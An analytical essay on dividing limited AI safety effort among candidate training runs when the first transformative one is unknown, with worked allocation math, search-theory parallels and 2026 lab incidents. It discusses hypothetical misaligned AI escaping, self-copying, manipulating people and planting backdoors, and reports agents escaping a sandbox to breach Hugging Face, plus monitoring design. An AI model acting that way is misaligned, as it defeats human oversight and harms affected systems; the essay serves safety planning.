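# Dividing AI safety effort when no one knows which project will first produce transformative AI

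## The problem of not knowing which project comes first

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technical research. Several companies are trying to build such systems. Many people who study the subject fear that one could cause a catastrophe if its makers fail to control its aims. AI safety is work to prevent such harm, and alignment is the part that tries to make a system pursue the aims people intend.

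A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, either from scratch or starting from an existing model. A project is a laboratory's effort to build a particular system, and it may include several runs, such as a long one that produces a general model and shorter ones that then teach it to write software or carry out tasks for a user. Care means the staff time, computing power, testing, review and delay that a laboratory spends on making one run safe. All of these are limited. An engineer who is testing one model has less time to test another, and delaying a run gives competitors more time to advance their own projects.

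No laboratory knows which training run will be the first to produce transformative AI. If one did, it could train its other models with ordinary precautions and save its best people, most expensive tests and longest delays for that run. Much of the published planning nevertheless assumes a developer who knows, or very nearly knows, which run it will be.

### A company that knows

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022), a grant-maker and writer on AI risk, used a method he calls nearcasting. Nearcasting means assuming that transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world much like today's. The assumption is probably wrong in its details, but it lets a writer discuss particular techniques and decisions instead of an indefinite future.

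In this nearcast, a fictional company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It would train a model on a wide range of tasks and reward the behaviour that human judges approve of. Magma also has between six months and two years to set up special safety measures before there is much chance that anyone else deploys a comparable system.

Magma faces two opposing dangers. Action risk is the danger of going ahead. Magma might unknowingly train its systems to pursue goals that nobody intended, and those systems might take control from people once they found a way to do so. Karnofsky thinks this might require only unrestricted access to the internet, which a misaligned system could use to exploit security holes, copy itself and manipulate people into helping it. Inaction risk is the danger of holding back, because another developer may then build the system,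 possibly with less care. Magma therefore has to avoid causing a catastrophe itself while also making it less likely that a less cautious developer causes one. Powerful, reasonably safe systems would help Magma deal with other developers, because it could use them to patch security holes, speed up alignment research or help governments monitor dangerous projects.

As one special measure, Magma might take code that its normal process has already passed as safe and re-examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. It might also search at length for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and train the system not to respond to them in that way. In one proposed test, Magma spends $10 million running a virtual environment in which a system has a chance to seize control. The company commits beforehand to shutting the system down at the end whatever happens, so that a system with a hidden aim of taking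 control has little reason to wait. Karnofsky would have Magma take several of these measures well past the point that a useful product would justify, which few companies could afford to do for every model they train.

Magma can concentrate its effort this way because in the scenario it has a date, a lead over its competitors and a system to work on. The scenario also depends on Magma not having already built transformative AI without noticing.

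### The date, the laboratory and the run

A real laboratory may lack any of these pieces of knowledge, and each gap damages the plan in a different way.

Uncertainty about the date matters because some safety measures take a long time however many people work on them. Karnofsky gives the example of a secure operating system, which could take much longer to develop than a fix for a particular security hole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operating system takes eighteen months and that Magma recognises twelve months ahead that transformative AI is coming. If Magma waits until then to start, it must hold back its finished AI system for six months. That delay fits within a two-year lead but uses up all of a six-month one. With only three months' warning, the delay grows to fifteen months.

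Starting too early is also risky. If a company with a twelve-month lead mistakes two ordinary models for transformative ones and holds each back for six months, it may have no lead left when a third model really is transformative. Its staff may also be less willing to believe a third warning.

Better forecasts would reduce both errors. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, urges laboratories to forecast their future models' capabilities and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. METR says they should at least test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely. Some developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. These practices give a laboratory some warning, but not enough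 to know years ahead when to begin work with a long lead time.

Two later plans respond to the unknown date by scheduling work early. *The Checklist*, a 2024 plan for the AI company Anthropic, places most of the necessary work in a stage called "Preparation", when the company's best models are not yet transformative. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer (2025) borrows the name Magma for a responsible developer that puts most of its safety resources into preparation, and less into current risks, until AI meaningfully speeds up research on AI software. Preparing early is sensible when the date is unknown, but both plans still rely on the developer to notice when one stage has ended and the next has begun. If it notices late, it will still be preparing for transformative AI after it has built it.

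Uncertainty about which laboratory will come first is different, because good forecasting inside one company does little to remove it. Karnofsky writes only about the leading laboratory, for convenience, and adds that he would say largely the same about any others. This is reasonable as advice on technique, but it does not settle where effort should go. An outside research group that spends a year fitting its tools to one company's models has achieved little if a competitor builds transformative AI first and cannot use the tools. A funder or a government has the same difficulty on a larger scale.

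Laboratories can also misjudge their own position. For example, a laboratory might believe that it leads by a year when its real lead is two months. If it pauses for ten months to carry out special measures, a rival with fewer precautions could produce the first transformative system in the meantime. Another laboratory might wrongly believe that it is behind and skip the measures because it expects someone else to need them. Both would be weighing action risk and inaction risk correctly, but from a false premise. Researchers have modeled how developers in technological races trade speed against precaution when they are unsure of each other's progress. Special measures kept inside one company protect only its own systems, and Karnofsky worries that a single incautious developer could make success very difficult for everyone.

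The laboratory that spends the most on safety does not always build the safest system either. It may back a line of alignment research that fails, while a competitor with a smaller safety budget happens to back one that works. A cautious laboratory that tests its own system thoroughly might then conclude that the competitor's is the better one to deploy.

Even if Magma knows the date and knows that it leads, it will still train many models in the decisive year. Some will be experiments, some will be small versions of larger systems, and some will be further-trained versions of a model that customers already use. Magma may not learn which of them is transformative until training is well advanced or complete. By then it will have missed the right time for certain measures. More accurate rewards shape a model while it learns, and Karnofsky wants Magma to guard against security holes throughout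 training, with extra attention once Magma begins to use powerful systems. A laboratory can audit a finished model, but it may have to retrain the model if the audit finds a serious fault.

Earlier runs can also do damage. Karnofsky describes an incautious laboratory that trains away whatever bad behaviour it happens to see and invests little in security, because it thinks its systems are not yet dangerous enough to threaten humanity. One of those systems escapes. It cannot take over anything, but it can leave backdoors in computer systems that a more capable successor can later use. The case is imagined, and it requires an early system that both escapes and leaves something its successors can find. But it shows that a laboratory could be right about which run will be transformative and still be wrong to save its care for that run.

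It may even become hard to say where one training run ends and the next begins. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, a think tank's case for earlier regulation, points to AI agents that would learn while in use. Such a system may have no final version on which a laboratory could concentrate its tests before release. The laboratory would have to decide how much change in a working system calls for a new review.

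Published discussion of the Magma scenario comes close to this problem without stating it. Two readers who worked through the scenario at length ended with seven questions for further research. One is how plausible the assumptions are. The readers suggest that the window of six months to two years may be the least likely case, because laboratories that cooperate could have longer, while laboratories that compete and steal each other's secrets could have less. Another is how Magma's strategy should change under different assumptions, for example if Magma were a government instead of a company. A third is how Magma should reprioritize the desirable properties of AI systems as those systems advance. None of the seven is about how Magma should divide its safety effort if it cannot tell which run, its own or another laboratory's, will first produce transformative AI. The same readers do propose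 that leading laboratories agree to deploy whichever system is best aligned, regardless of who built it. This would make it less important which laboratory is first, but each laboratory would still have to decide how to divide its effort among its own runs.

### Whether one run has to be decisive

The argument so far assumes that one run will matter far more than the others. The usual reason is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills or permanently disempowers everyone.

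Taken loosely, the phrase applies to too many situations. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, but this is no cause for alarm because the assumption is almost certainly true. People also get some difficult things right the first time. The engineers of the Moon landing did so by learning what they needed in settings where mistakes did less harm. The concern is more serious for AI if failure is reasonably likely and developers can't learn enough from weaker systems. They could fail to learn enough if a system that wanted power behaved well until it had a real chance of getting it.

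In a more exact version, the critical try comes when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people can rely partly on the AI being unable to do so, but afterwards they depend on what it chooses to do. Analysis of the phrase distinguishes four forms of this advantage, and the last column of the table adds what each would mean for a laboratory that can take only limited care.

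| Form of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Prospects of avoiding it | Where care would have to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without the cooperation of any other | Possible, if defences and other institutions stay strong relative to each system | To the run, or line of runs, that produces the agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to act together and choose to | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others | To every system in the set, and to the channels between them |
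| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication does not prevent it | To faults and incentives that the systems have in common |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to notice and correct each case | To detection and repair, much of it after release |

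Only the unilateral form fits the idea of one decisive run, and only roughly. One "agent" in this analysis can include many copies of a model, later versions with the same goals, and new systems that the old ones trained to share those goals, and these may come from several runs. An attempt to take over would also have some probability of success, so there might be a series of systems, each somewhat more likely to succeed than the one before, with no clear first. Developers might not know when they had reached the critical point, and if they survived it, they would still face the next one.

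The first transformative run also differs from a critical try because it is defined by its effect on the world rather than by danger. It is the training run that first yields transformative AI, if there is a single such run. A system that automated much of scientific research under effective supervision could transform the economy without ever being able to take over, while a system with exceptional skill at breaking into computers could be extremely dangerous before it had changed the economy much. A laboratory that watches only for transformative effects may therefore miss a critical try.

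Some people expect gradual progress rather than a decisive run of either kind. They picture laboratories training systems slightly more capable than humans, making sure these are aligned, and using them to help train the next systems, which are slightly more capable again. A company in this position repeatedly decides whether to release something a little stronger, and perhaps a little more dangerous, than what is already in use. According to Karnofsky, many of those who expect success picture this, while many of those most confident of failure imagine a rather sudden move from limited systems to extraordinarily capable ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the jumps in capability will be, which he does not claim to know. He thinks anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent is too confident.

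Gradual change would not remove the danger. Karnofsky points out that each time developers use aligned systems to train more capable ones, there is a new risk that the old safeguards will stop working, for example because the systems have become able to collude. People could also lose control without any AI or group of AIs gaining a decisive advantage. Organisations might hand one decision after another to AIs because those that kept humans in charge would fall behind.

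The allocation problem arises in both pictures, but in different forms. If a single run is decisive, a mistake on it may be impossible to repair, yet a laboratory must divide its safety effort among candidate runs without knowing which of them, if any, will be the decisive one. Each candidate has an arrival chance, which is the probability that it will be the first transformative run. Within one laboratory these chances normally add up to less than one, because another laboratory may be first. Most of the effort spent on candidates that turn out not to be decisive will do nothing for the decisive run, apart from the tools and experience that carry over.

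If change is gradual, no single project comes first, and the chance that a single run produces transformative AI no longer has a clear meaning. The laboratory instead has to estimate how much risk each system adds and how much of that risk another month of safety work would remove. It can learn from small failures and shift its effort accordingly. It also has to keep doing safety work, because every new system needs some and a fault it misses in one may pass to the systems that one helps train.

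## Dividing a limited safety effort among candidate runs

A short calculation gives a rule for dividing safety effort among candidate runs. The examples below illustrate the rule with invented amounts of effort and levels of risk.

### The rule

Run i has an arrival chance pᵢ. The laboratory gives it care cᵢ, measured here in staff-weeks. If run i turns out to be the first transformative run, it leads to a catastrophe with probability r(cᵢ), which falls as care increases. If another run comes first, the care spent on run i changes nothing. The total risk is

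R = p₁r(c₁) + p₂r(c₂) + … + pₙr(cₙ),

and the laboratory wants the smallest R it can get from a total of C staff-weeks.

Suppose it considers moving one staff-week from run 2 to run 1. Write |r′(c)| for the amount by which one more staff-week lowers a run's risk when the run already has c staff-weeks. The move lowers the risk on run 1 by |r′(c₁)|, but this helps only if run 1 is the one that matters, so the expected gain is p₁|r′(c₁)|. The expected loss on run 2 is p₂|r′(c₂)|. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, the laboratory should keep moving effort. It should stop when the two are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of runs, so the best division satisfies

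pᵢ|r′(cᵢ)| = λ for every run that gets any care,

where λ is the same number for all of them. A run gets no care if even its first staff-week would reduce total risk by less than λ. The number λ also has a practical meaning, because it is the amount by which total risk would fall if the laboratory found one more staff-week.

The best split depends only on the ratios between the runs' chances of being first. A laboratory might have three runs with chances of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. If it then learns that a competitor has a 50 per cent chance of being first, its own chances fall to 35, 10 and 5 per cent, but the best split of its staff-weeks stays the same. λ halves, so the laboratory has less reason to add staff to its own runs.

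Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, applies the same reasoning to the choice between whole lines of research. The relative value of two kinds of work is the odds ratio (how much more likely one situation is than the other) multiplied by the leverage ratio (how much more good the work does there). Work for an unlikely situation can be the better choice if it does enough good. Coast guards face this choice when they do not know whether a missing person is on a raft or in the water. According to INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), looking for a raft first may give the best chance of finding the person, but looking for a swimmer first gives a better chance of finding them alive.

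### Three ways that risk might fall

The laboratory cannot use the rule to calculate an allocation until it knows how quickly risk falls as care increases. The table shows how 60 staff-weeks would be divided, under three assumptions about that rate, among runs with 70, 20 and 10 per cent chances of being the first to produce transformative AI.

| How risk falls with care c | What the rule implies | Staff-weeks for the 70%, 20% and 10% runs |
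|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of c | Care in proportion to the arrival chance | 42, 12, 6 |
| In proportion to 1/c | Care in proportion to the square root of the arrival chance | 31, 17, 12 |
| In proportion to exp(−0.05c) | About 14 more staff-weeks for each doubling of the arrival chance | 41, 16, 2 |

If returns are logarithmic, as a 2015 model of the timing of safety work also assumes, each doubling of care removes the same amount of risk. One more staff-week on a run that already receives care c then reduces its risk by an amount proportional to 1/c. Setting pᵢ/cᵢ equal across the runs gives each run a share of care equal to its share of the total chance of producing transformative AI first. Returns cannot be logarithmic at every level of care, because risk would be infinite at zero care and negative at very high care, but the curve may describe the range in between fairly well.

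If risk is proportional to 1/c, doubling care halves the risk, and the next staff-week reduces it by an amount proportional to 1/c². The rule then makes pᵢ/cᵢ² equal across the runs. Returns diminish faster than in the logarithmic case, so some of the most likely run's care shifts to the other two.

With the exponential curve, by contrast, every 14 staff-weeks spent on a run halve its risk, however many the laboratory has already spent. The first staff-week on a neglected run also has only limited value. The likeliest run gets all of the first 25 staff-weeks, and the two likeliest runs share the next 28 equally before the third run gets any. A laboratory with 50 staff-weeks would therefore be right to spend none on the third run, even though it has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive.

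Nobody knows which curve is closest to the truth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge and each fixed addition halves the danger, as in the exponential curve. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

Choosing the wrong curve may add little risk. Suppose the exponential curve is correct and a run with no care has a 20 per cent risk. The best split then leaves a total risk of 5.3 per cent. A laboratory that wrongly assumed logarithmic returns would end up with 5.4 per cent, and one that used the 1/c split would have about 5.8 per cent. An even split, which ignores the arrival chances, leaves more risk, at 7.4 per cent. Putting all the effort into the favourite leaves 6.7 per cent, nearly all of it from the two runs that got no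 care.

### The same problem in naval search

During the Second World War the US Navy needed efficient ways to find hostile submarines. Bernard Koopman, the founder of search theory, wrote up the mathematics of this problem in 1946. In his model, a searcher knows the chance that a target is in each of several areas and must divide limited effort among them. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the general problem of dividing effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) treated search as an extension of that problem.

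Dividing safety effort among training runs is the same mathematical problem as dividing search effort among areas, if every run starts with the same risk and care removes some fraction of it. A searcher tries to maximise the chance of finding the target. This is the sum, over all areas, of the chance that the target is there times the chance that the effort spent there would find it. In the safety problem, training runs replace areas and staff-weeks of care replace hours of search. Minimising total risk means maximising the sum, over all runs, of the chance that the run is the first to produce transformative AI times the fraction of its risk that care removes.

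The solutions match too. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) describes the best plan in terms of a rate of return. The searcher starts in the area where the next hour brings the highest return, continues until the return there falls to that of the next-best area, and then works on both. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives Koopman's version for a searcher who moves at random, which leads to an exponential curve. An area gets effort only if its probability exceeds a threshold that depends on the total effort available. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extends the solution to other curves, since the exponential suits many military searches but not every other use.

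The comparison is imperfect because extra care can delay a run and so change which run comes first, whereas searching for a wreck doesn't move it. Searchers also learn something about where the wreck is as they search, but people learn little about whether a run will be transformative by improving its safeguards, unless that work includes testing the model's capabilities.

### The cost of not knowing

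Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff-weeks to divide among ten runs, each equally likely to be the first transformative one. The risk on a run that receives c staff-weeks is 0.2·exp(−0.05c), so it starts at 20 per cent and halves with roughly every 14 staff-weeks added. If the laboratory knew which run would be first, it would spend all 100 staff-weeks there and reduce the risk to about 0.13 per cent. Without that knowledge, its best plan is to give each run 10 staff-weeks, which leaves a risk of 12.1 per cent, about ninety times as high. To reach 0.13 per cent without knowing, it would need 1,000 staff-weeks, or 100 for each run.

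Putting all the effort into one run would be worse. The laboratory would be almost safe if it guessed correctly, but nine times out of ten it would face the full 20 per cent risk, for an average of 18 per cent. Partial information would help a great deal. If tests narrowed the ten candidates to two, the laboratory could give each 50 staff-weeks and reduce the risk to 1.6 per cent.

How much ignorance raises the risk depends on the curve. If risk were proportional to 1/c, not knowing which run will produce transformative AI first would multiply the risk by ten instead of ninety. The increase is greatest when concentrated effort works very well, and this would also make the special measures in Karnofsky's Magma scenario attractive.

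Laboratories may still be able to concentrate safety effort within each run. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests that they reserve expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of the tasks, the total cost rises by only 9 per cent. The laboratory would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, but this may be easier than recognising the decisive run. A request to change the laboratory's own training code is plainly riskier than a request to correct a customer's grammar, whichever model receives it.

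### Runs that come one after another

So far the laboratory has committed all its care in advance. In practice many runs follow one another, and a laboratory need not pay for care on the fifth run if the third turns out to be transformative. The relevant chance is then the probability that a run is transformative given that no earlier run was:

hᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁).

The laboratory spends effort on care for run i only if it reaches run i, and the care can help only in that case. The probability of reaching the run multiplies both the expected effort and the expected benefit, so it cancels out. This leaves hᵢ|r′(cᵢ)| = λ, and a run with a higher conditional chance hᵢ should get more care.

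This can reverse the earlier ranking. Suppose the 70, 20 and 10 per cent runs take place in that order. The first has a 70 per cent chance of producing transformative AI. If it doesn't, the second has a 67 per cent chance, because 20 is two-thirds of the remaining 30. If neither does, the third is certain to. On the exponential curve, the third run should now get about 7 staff-weeks more than the first, although a plan made entirely in advance gave it only 2 staff-weeks in total.

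In the ten-run example, the conditional chance starts at 10 per cent and rises to 100 per cent on the last run. Suppose the laboratory's limit of 100 staff-weeks applies to its average total rather than to its total in every case. Because it will probably not reach the later runs, it can spend 18 staff-weeks on each run it does reach, which lowers the risk from 12.1 to 8.1 per cent. Increasing the effort from 9 staff-weeks on the first run to 55 on the tenth lowers the risk further, to 6.9 per cent. However, the laboratory must be able to find the extra staff, since it would spend about 250 staff-weeks in total if it reached the tenth run.

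The saving exists only if unused effort is worth something elsewhere. If the staff-weeks come from a single stock that has no other use, the laboratory should go back to the original chances pᵢ. Learning that early runs were not transformative would not change its plan, because the chances of all the remaining runs would rise by the same factor. Engler reports that Koopman found the same for a search of two areas. If a first search fails and the searcher then distributes extra effort in the best way, each area's total is the same as if the searcher had planned to use all the effort from the beginning.

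The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how to revise the probability assigned to each run. After two years of failed searches, the French accident investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a new map of where the wreck might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how they made it. They started with a probability for each location, reduced it according to how likely the earlier searches would have been to find a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to one. Searchers using the map found the wreck after a week. A training run that ends without producing transformative AI is like a perfect search of one area that finds nothing, because its probability falls to zero and the others rise to keep the total at one.

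A real laboratory can't be certain that one of its planned runs will produce transformative AI, so the chance that the next run will do so need not rise just because earlier runs did not. If every new run has a 10 per cent chance regardless of what came before, the laboratory should take the same care with each. It should take more care when it has reason to think the next run is more likely to succeed than the last, for example because the model is much larger or the previous one came close.

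*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Its model, which divides one laboratory's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, favours doing much of the safety research early. In one scenario, taking computing power from customers for early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, though the scenario starts from forecasters' judgments, not measurements. The results differ because safety knowledge in Gan's model carries over to every later system, so research protects more systems if it is done early, an advantage that care for a single run lacks. A laboratory could reasonably do its general research early and save much of its run-specific work for runs with a high conditional chance.

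### When a little care achieves nothing

The rule assumes that each staff-week spent on a run does less good than the one before. This is not true of many safety measures. For example, a team may need weeks to learn how a model was trained and to adapt its tools before it can find any faults.

Suppose that the first 10 staff-weeks on any run in the ten-run example go on this kind of preparation and reduce no risk. An even split now leaves the risk at the full 20 per cent. The best plan is to give four runs 25 staff-weeks each and the other six nothing, which lowers the risk to 15.8 per cent. Since all ten are equally likely, the laboratory could pick the four at random. The equal-returns rule would not have led to this plan, because moving any single staff-week away from an even split does not seem worthwhile.

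When care comes in indivisible packages, such as a complete audit, a laboratory can compare whole packages instead. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* studies a searcher who pays a fixed cost to look in a box and may miss an object that is there. If the reward is the same in every box, the searcher does best either to stop or to look in the box with the highest ratio of success probability to cost, where success probability is the chance that the object is there times the chance of detecting it if it is. A laboratory can similarly rank audits by arrival chance times the risk the audit would remove, divided by its cost. This is only a rough guide when the budget is fixed, because a large audit may use up money that would have paid for two smaller ones.

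Developers do not always choose safety measures this way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer that shares the relevant concerns and is only short of time will pick the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they take. A developer acting under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will instead pick whatever satisfies those groups with the fewest resources. An outside assessor who wants the same paperwork for every release could push a laboratory to divide its safety effort equally among runs, even when one is far more likely to matter than the others.

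### Failures that runs have in common

Runs from one laboratory often share training methods, data and tests, so a fault in one is likely to appear in others. This does not by itself change the formula for R, because only the first run's risk counts, whether or not the others would also have failed. But a shared weakness can make care less effective on every run.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory's methods miss the fault that matters, in which case the risk stays at 20 per cent however much care a run receives. The best split is unchanged, because the value of a staff-week falls by a tenth on every run. But the informed laboratory's risk rises from 0.13 to 2.1 per cent, while the uninformed one's rises only from 12.1 to 12.9 per cent, so not knowing which run will be decisive makes the risk about six times as high instead of about ninety. Some effort should then go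 to finding different methods, which could help whichever run comes first.

A shared weakness also makes clean test results less reassuring. Flight 447 carried two recorders with underwater beacons, and ships listened for 31 days without hearing either. If both beacons had failed, the silence was poor evidence about where the wreck lay. According to the *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), it would have been better to jointly estimate the chances of beacon failure and of each location. A laboratory whose ten runs have all passed the same audit should likewise ask how probable those passes would be if the audit could not detect the fault.

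### Doubtful arrival chances

Arrival chances have to be judgments, because there are no past cases of transformative AI to count. Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, but Stone, who extended his theory, told INFORMS that the theory is hard to apply without them.

Overconfident forecasts can increase total risk. Suppose a laboratory believes the chances are 70, 20 and 10 per cent and uses the 41, 16 and 2 split, but better-informed people would put them at 40, 30 and 30. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and the exponential curve, total risk under the better-informed estimates is 9.0 per cent for the laboratory's split, 7.3 per cent for the best split and 7.4 per cent for an even split. A laboratory with little confidence in its forecasts should therefore stay closer to an even split than its forecasts alone would suggest.

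Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that when all locations are equally likely and equally easy to search, the best plan has the same chance of success wherever the target is. Likewise, the risk in the ten-run example is 12.1 per cent whichever run comes first. When the chances are unequal, the risk depends on which run comes first. Under the 41, 16 and 2 split, it is 2.5 per cent if the favourite does and 17.7 per cent if the outsider does. Hong also shows that the only plan certain to maximise the true chance of success, and not just the planner's estimate of it, puts all the effort on the target's actual location, which the planner would have to know already.

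When forecasters disagree, a laboratory can average their probabilities and then find the best split, or find the best split for each forecaster and average those splits. If it accepts the averaged probabilities as its own, it should expect the first method to do at least as well as the second. Hong gives examples in which the second would have done better given where the target really was. These examples do not justify preferring the second method in general, because the laboratory cannot tell beforehand whether it is in such a case.

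Leaving the right run off the list is a more serious mistake. A search cannot succeed if the target lies outside the area it covers, and Hong notes that the initial model in the search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370 had this fault. A laboratory might list its large training runs and overlook a short period of further training that gives an existing model a decisive new ability. The laboratory can set aside some probability for a run that nobody has thought of, but it cannot do work specific to that run and can only keep staff and tools ready.

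### Danger after the first transformative run

The formula for R counts only the first transformative run. In Gan's models, danger instead builds up, partly with each month that a system is in use and partly with each step to a more capable one. The safety effort each system gets should then depend on how much danger it adds, as when progress is gradual, and the first transformative system might not add the most.

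In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this. A safety tax is how much a developer must spend on safety relative to capability. Some problems need a large effort once and very little afterwards, as when engineers learn to build with fire-resistant materials. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Most technologies combine the two, so he expects the required tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. A laboratory that spent its whole safety effort on the first human-level system would then have none left for the systems that need the most.

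Suppose a first transformative system will certainly be followed by a more capable one. The first starts with a risk of 20 per cent and the successor with 40, and each staff-week is half as effective on the successor. To minimise the sum of the two risks, a laboratory with 60 staff-weeks should assign 20 to the first system and 40 to the successor. Assigning all 60 to the first would cut its risk to 1 per cent but leave the successor's at 40. The split could change if the first system proved able to do safety research, since staff-weeks on the successor might then achieve much more.

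## Matching review to what a run shows

A laboratory can update its estimate of the chance that a run will produce transformative AI while the run is under way. It can start with a moderate level of care, test the model as it develops, and add care if the results suggest that the run matters more than expected. AI companies already do something similar with their capability thresholds.

Most of these thresholds concern help with weapons or cyberattacks rather than transformative AI itself. The closest ones concern the automation of AI research. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable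 level for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

A laboratory cannot observe a lasting change in the pace of progress until months after the first transformative training run, when the resulting model has already been in use for some time. Anthropic also counts a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, which gives an earlier signal but makes the threshold partly a forecast. When it revised the definition in July 2026, it admitted that this threshold had been hard to put into practical terms. A laboratory therefore needs other evidence, and the evidence available changes between planning a run and releasing the model.

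### Before training

Suppose a laboratory is planning a long run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The laboratory knows how much computing power the run will use, which tasks the model will practise, and how earlier models and small trial versions have performed. It can use this information to estimate the run's arrival chance, choose the protections that must be ready on the first day, and decide whether to start.

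Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be a poor guide to importance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less computing power for training than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. A laboratory that ranked the two runs by computing power alone would have reviewed the less capable model more carefully. OpenAI's framework says that new reasoning methods can unlock capabilities with less training than before, which probably explains the difference.

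A more recent proposal has a similar weakness. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders suggested in December 2026 that companies agree on shared capability limits and prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed one. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

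Forecasts can still trigger review. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, its higher level of danger. This is a change from 2023, when OpenAI said that a joint board with Microsoft approved the deployment of the most capable models but did not decide whether to train them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind also relies on forecasts, estimating when a model will reach a threshold and preparing safeguards to match.

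Review at this stage can miss an ability that nobody predicted or a short run that nobody listed.

### At checkpoints during training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that is still in training. The laboratory can test one to compare the model with its forecast and change its plans before using the rest of its computing power. Under its framework, OpenAI chooses a suitable checkpoint for review if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

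OpenAI faced such a decision with Astra, a model it was still developing in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal evaluations, the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's immediate response was to monitor all of Astra's tool use from 7 August, including outside RL training and evaluations. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at this level.

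OpenAI thus applied extra care for 25 days because of a suspicion that turned out to be correct. If it had waited until it was sure, Astra would have spent those days under weaker monitoring. But the company was only partly prepared for the result. The 2025 framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a revision only after Astra might already have reached it. At that point, some work on the model was continuing under stricter security, and much of it remained on hold.

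Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) treats this breach and the Astra finding as separate reasons for the new rules. No review before release could have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the model.

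The incident also shows a danger in concentrating care. As the rule for dividing care recommends, OpenAI had focused its limited monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use and its frontier RL training runs. It had not covered every test and training run that involved tools, so some dangerous work had no monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

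OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a suspicious event. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

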